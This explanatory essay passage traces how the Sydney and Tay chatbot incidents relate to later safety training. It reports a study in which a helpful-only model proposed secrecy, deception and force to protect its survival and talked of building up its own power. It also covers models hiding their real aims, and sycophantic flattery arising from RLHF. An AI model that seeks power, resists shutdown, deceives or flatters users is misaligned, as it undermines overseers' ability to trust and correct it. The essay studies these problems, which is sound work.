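For a 2024 talk about Bing Chat, Willison compiled a list of background links that includes Anthropic's account of how it designed the personality of its model Claude. The subjects are related, since Microsoft had also designed a personality for its chatbot, which then behaved in ways Microsoft didn't want. But Willison chose the link, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic itself mentioned Sydney when it announced its work on persona vectors in 2025, as an example of a chatbot whose personality had changed unexpectedly.

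### Training a model not to ask for power

The training research closest to Sydney's wish for freedom and power appeared in October 2023. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained Anthropic's models against five tendencies: stating a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, seeking risk, and insisting on an identity of their own. They trace the project to the company's own tests rather than to Sydney. Those results, published in December 2022, two months before Roose met Sydney, showed that models trained with RLHF had expressed such wishes.

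The researchers asked one of Anthropic's own models, trained only to be helpful, how it would protect something essential to its survival. It proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. A model also trained to be harmless gave a milder answer but still suggested "building up my own power", so ordinary safety training had not reliably removed this kind of talk.

Kundu and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which had a model judge replies, as in *Constitutional AI*. One used specific principles against each tendency. The other asked the judging model, in various wordings, which reply was best for humanity. This general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones for recognizing the unwanted statements, but only in the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters. Assistants trained on the general principle consistently denied any interest in power or survival.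 One replied to the question about survival that "my role is to serve humanity, not to ensure my own survival".

That is close to the opposite of an AI-supremacist statement, and the researchers deliberately trained for it. They did not assume that the models had desires. They also warned that removing the statements might not make a system safer, because a more capable model might learn to state aims that differ from its hidden ones.

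The graded claims can now stand side by side.

| Later work | Episode | Grade | Main reason the developers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic red-teaming, Perez and colleagues | Tay | Stated reason | Human testers miss failures |
| Adversarial conversations, Xu and colleagues | Tay | Cited example | Models learn offensive language from people |
| Release framework and tests, Dinan and colleagues | Tay | Cited example | Models can harm the people who talk to them |
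| InstructGPT | GPT-3's takeover talk | Timing only | False facts, toxic text, ignored instructions |
| GPT-4's safety training | Sydney | Timing only | Harmful requests and needless refusals |
| Training against stated desires, Kundu and colleagues | Sydney | Timing only | Test results from December 2022 |
| Persona vectors | Sydney | Cited example | Personalities can change unexpectedly |

Tay has the strongest record of influence on later safety training, although it said the least about machines and humans. One explanation is that its failure was easy to study, since researchers already had methods for detecting hate speech and could apply them to a chatbot's output. Microsoft had also publicly admitted an oversight, which Perez and colleagues could quote. Sydney's failure was stranger, and the company that had trained the underlying model did not discuss it in detail.

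### Flat denials and flattery

Some people suspect that companies overreacted to Sydney out of fear, and trained chatbots to flatly deny any inner life or to flatter users to avoid more arguments with them.

Training can produce flat denials. When asked about a right to self-identity, one of Kundu and colleagues' assistants answered, "I do not have independent agency or consciousness." Another described AI systems as tools. Both answered "No" to nearly every question about whether they would express a given belief or wish, including one about welcoming immigrants, so the yes-or-no tests became useless for them. The assistant trained without human judgments of helpfulness also became evasive when it was trained for too long. Adding those judgments prevented this.

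Sydney is an unlikely origin for the practice of training chatbots not to claim feelings. Sparrow's rule against such claims dates from 2022, before Sydney's outbursts, and Glaese and colleagues based it on the concern that people rely too much on a system that seems human. Microsoft's rule that Bing Chat must not discuss sentience was almost certainly a reaction to the outbursts, but it was an instruction in the prompt, not a change in training.

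A rule against claiming feelings is also less strict than a requirement to deny them. A chatbot can obey Sparrow's rule by saying nothing about its inner life, or by saying that nobody knows. A model trained to say "I do not have consciousness" would presumably say it whether or not it was true, so its denial is about as informative as Sydney's claim to be sentient.

In The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, Parakhin, who knew Sydney well, gives his account of how ChatGPT became so agreeable. He says the original plan for its memory feature was to let users see and edit the profile the system had made of them. People reacted badly to remarks such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he wrote. He admitted that his own profile had upset him too.

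Parakhin does not blame Sydney. His account also suggests that people dislike being criticized by a chatbot, but the criticism he describes came from a profile, not a quarrel. He had worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI, so when he recalls arguments with "my team" he may be describing Microsoft's experience, and it is unclear how directly he knew OpenAI's reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", which confirms the result but not Parakhin's explanation for it.

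RLHF can produce flattery even without episodes like Sydney. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the final step of training then makes agreement more common. Anthropic had already found in December 2022 that large models tended to side with the user. OpenAI warned of "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs" in a post on 16 February 2023, when it was too early for any retraining in response to Sydney.

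Fear of another Sydney could still have made the problem worse if reviewers marked down replies that contradicted a user. A chatbot trained this way would not have argued with a moviegoer over the date, but it would have agreed with a user who insisted in 2023 that the year was 2022. There is no public evidence that any company told reviewers to do this, and models in 2026 don't behave as if every company had. Some of the models that Guey and colleagues tested objected to abuse or ended the task.
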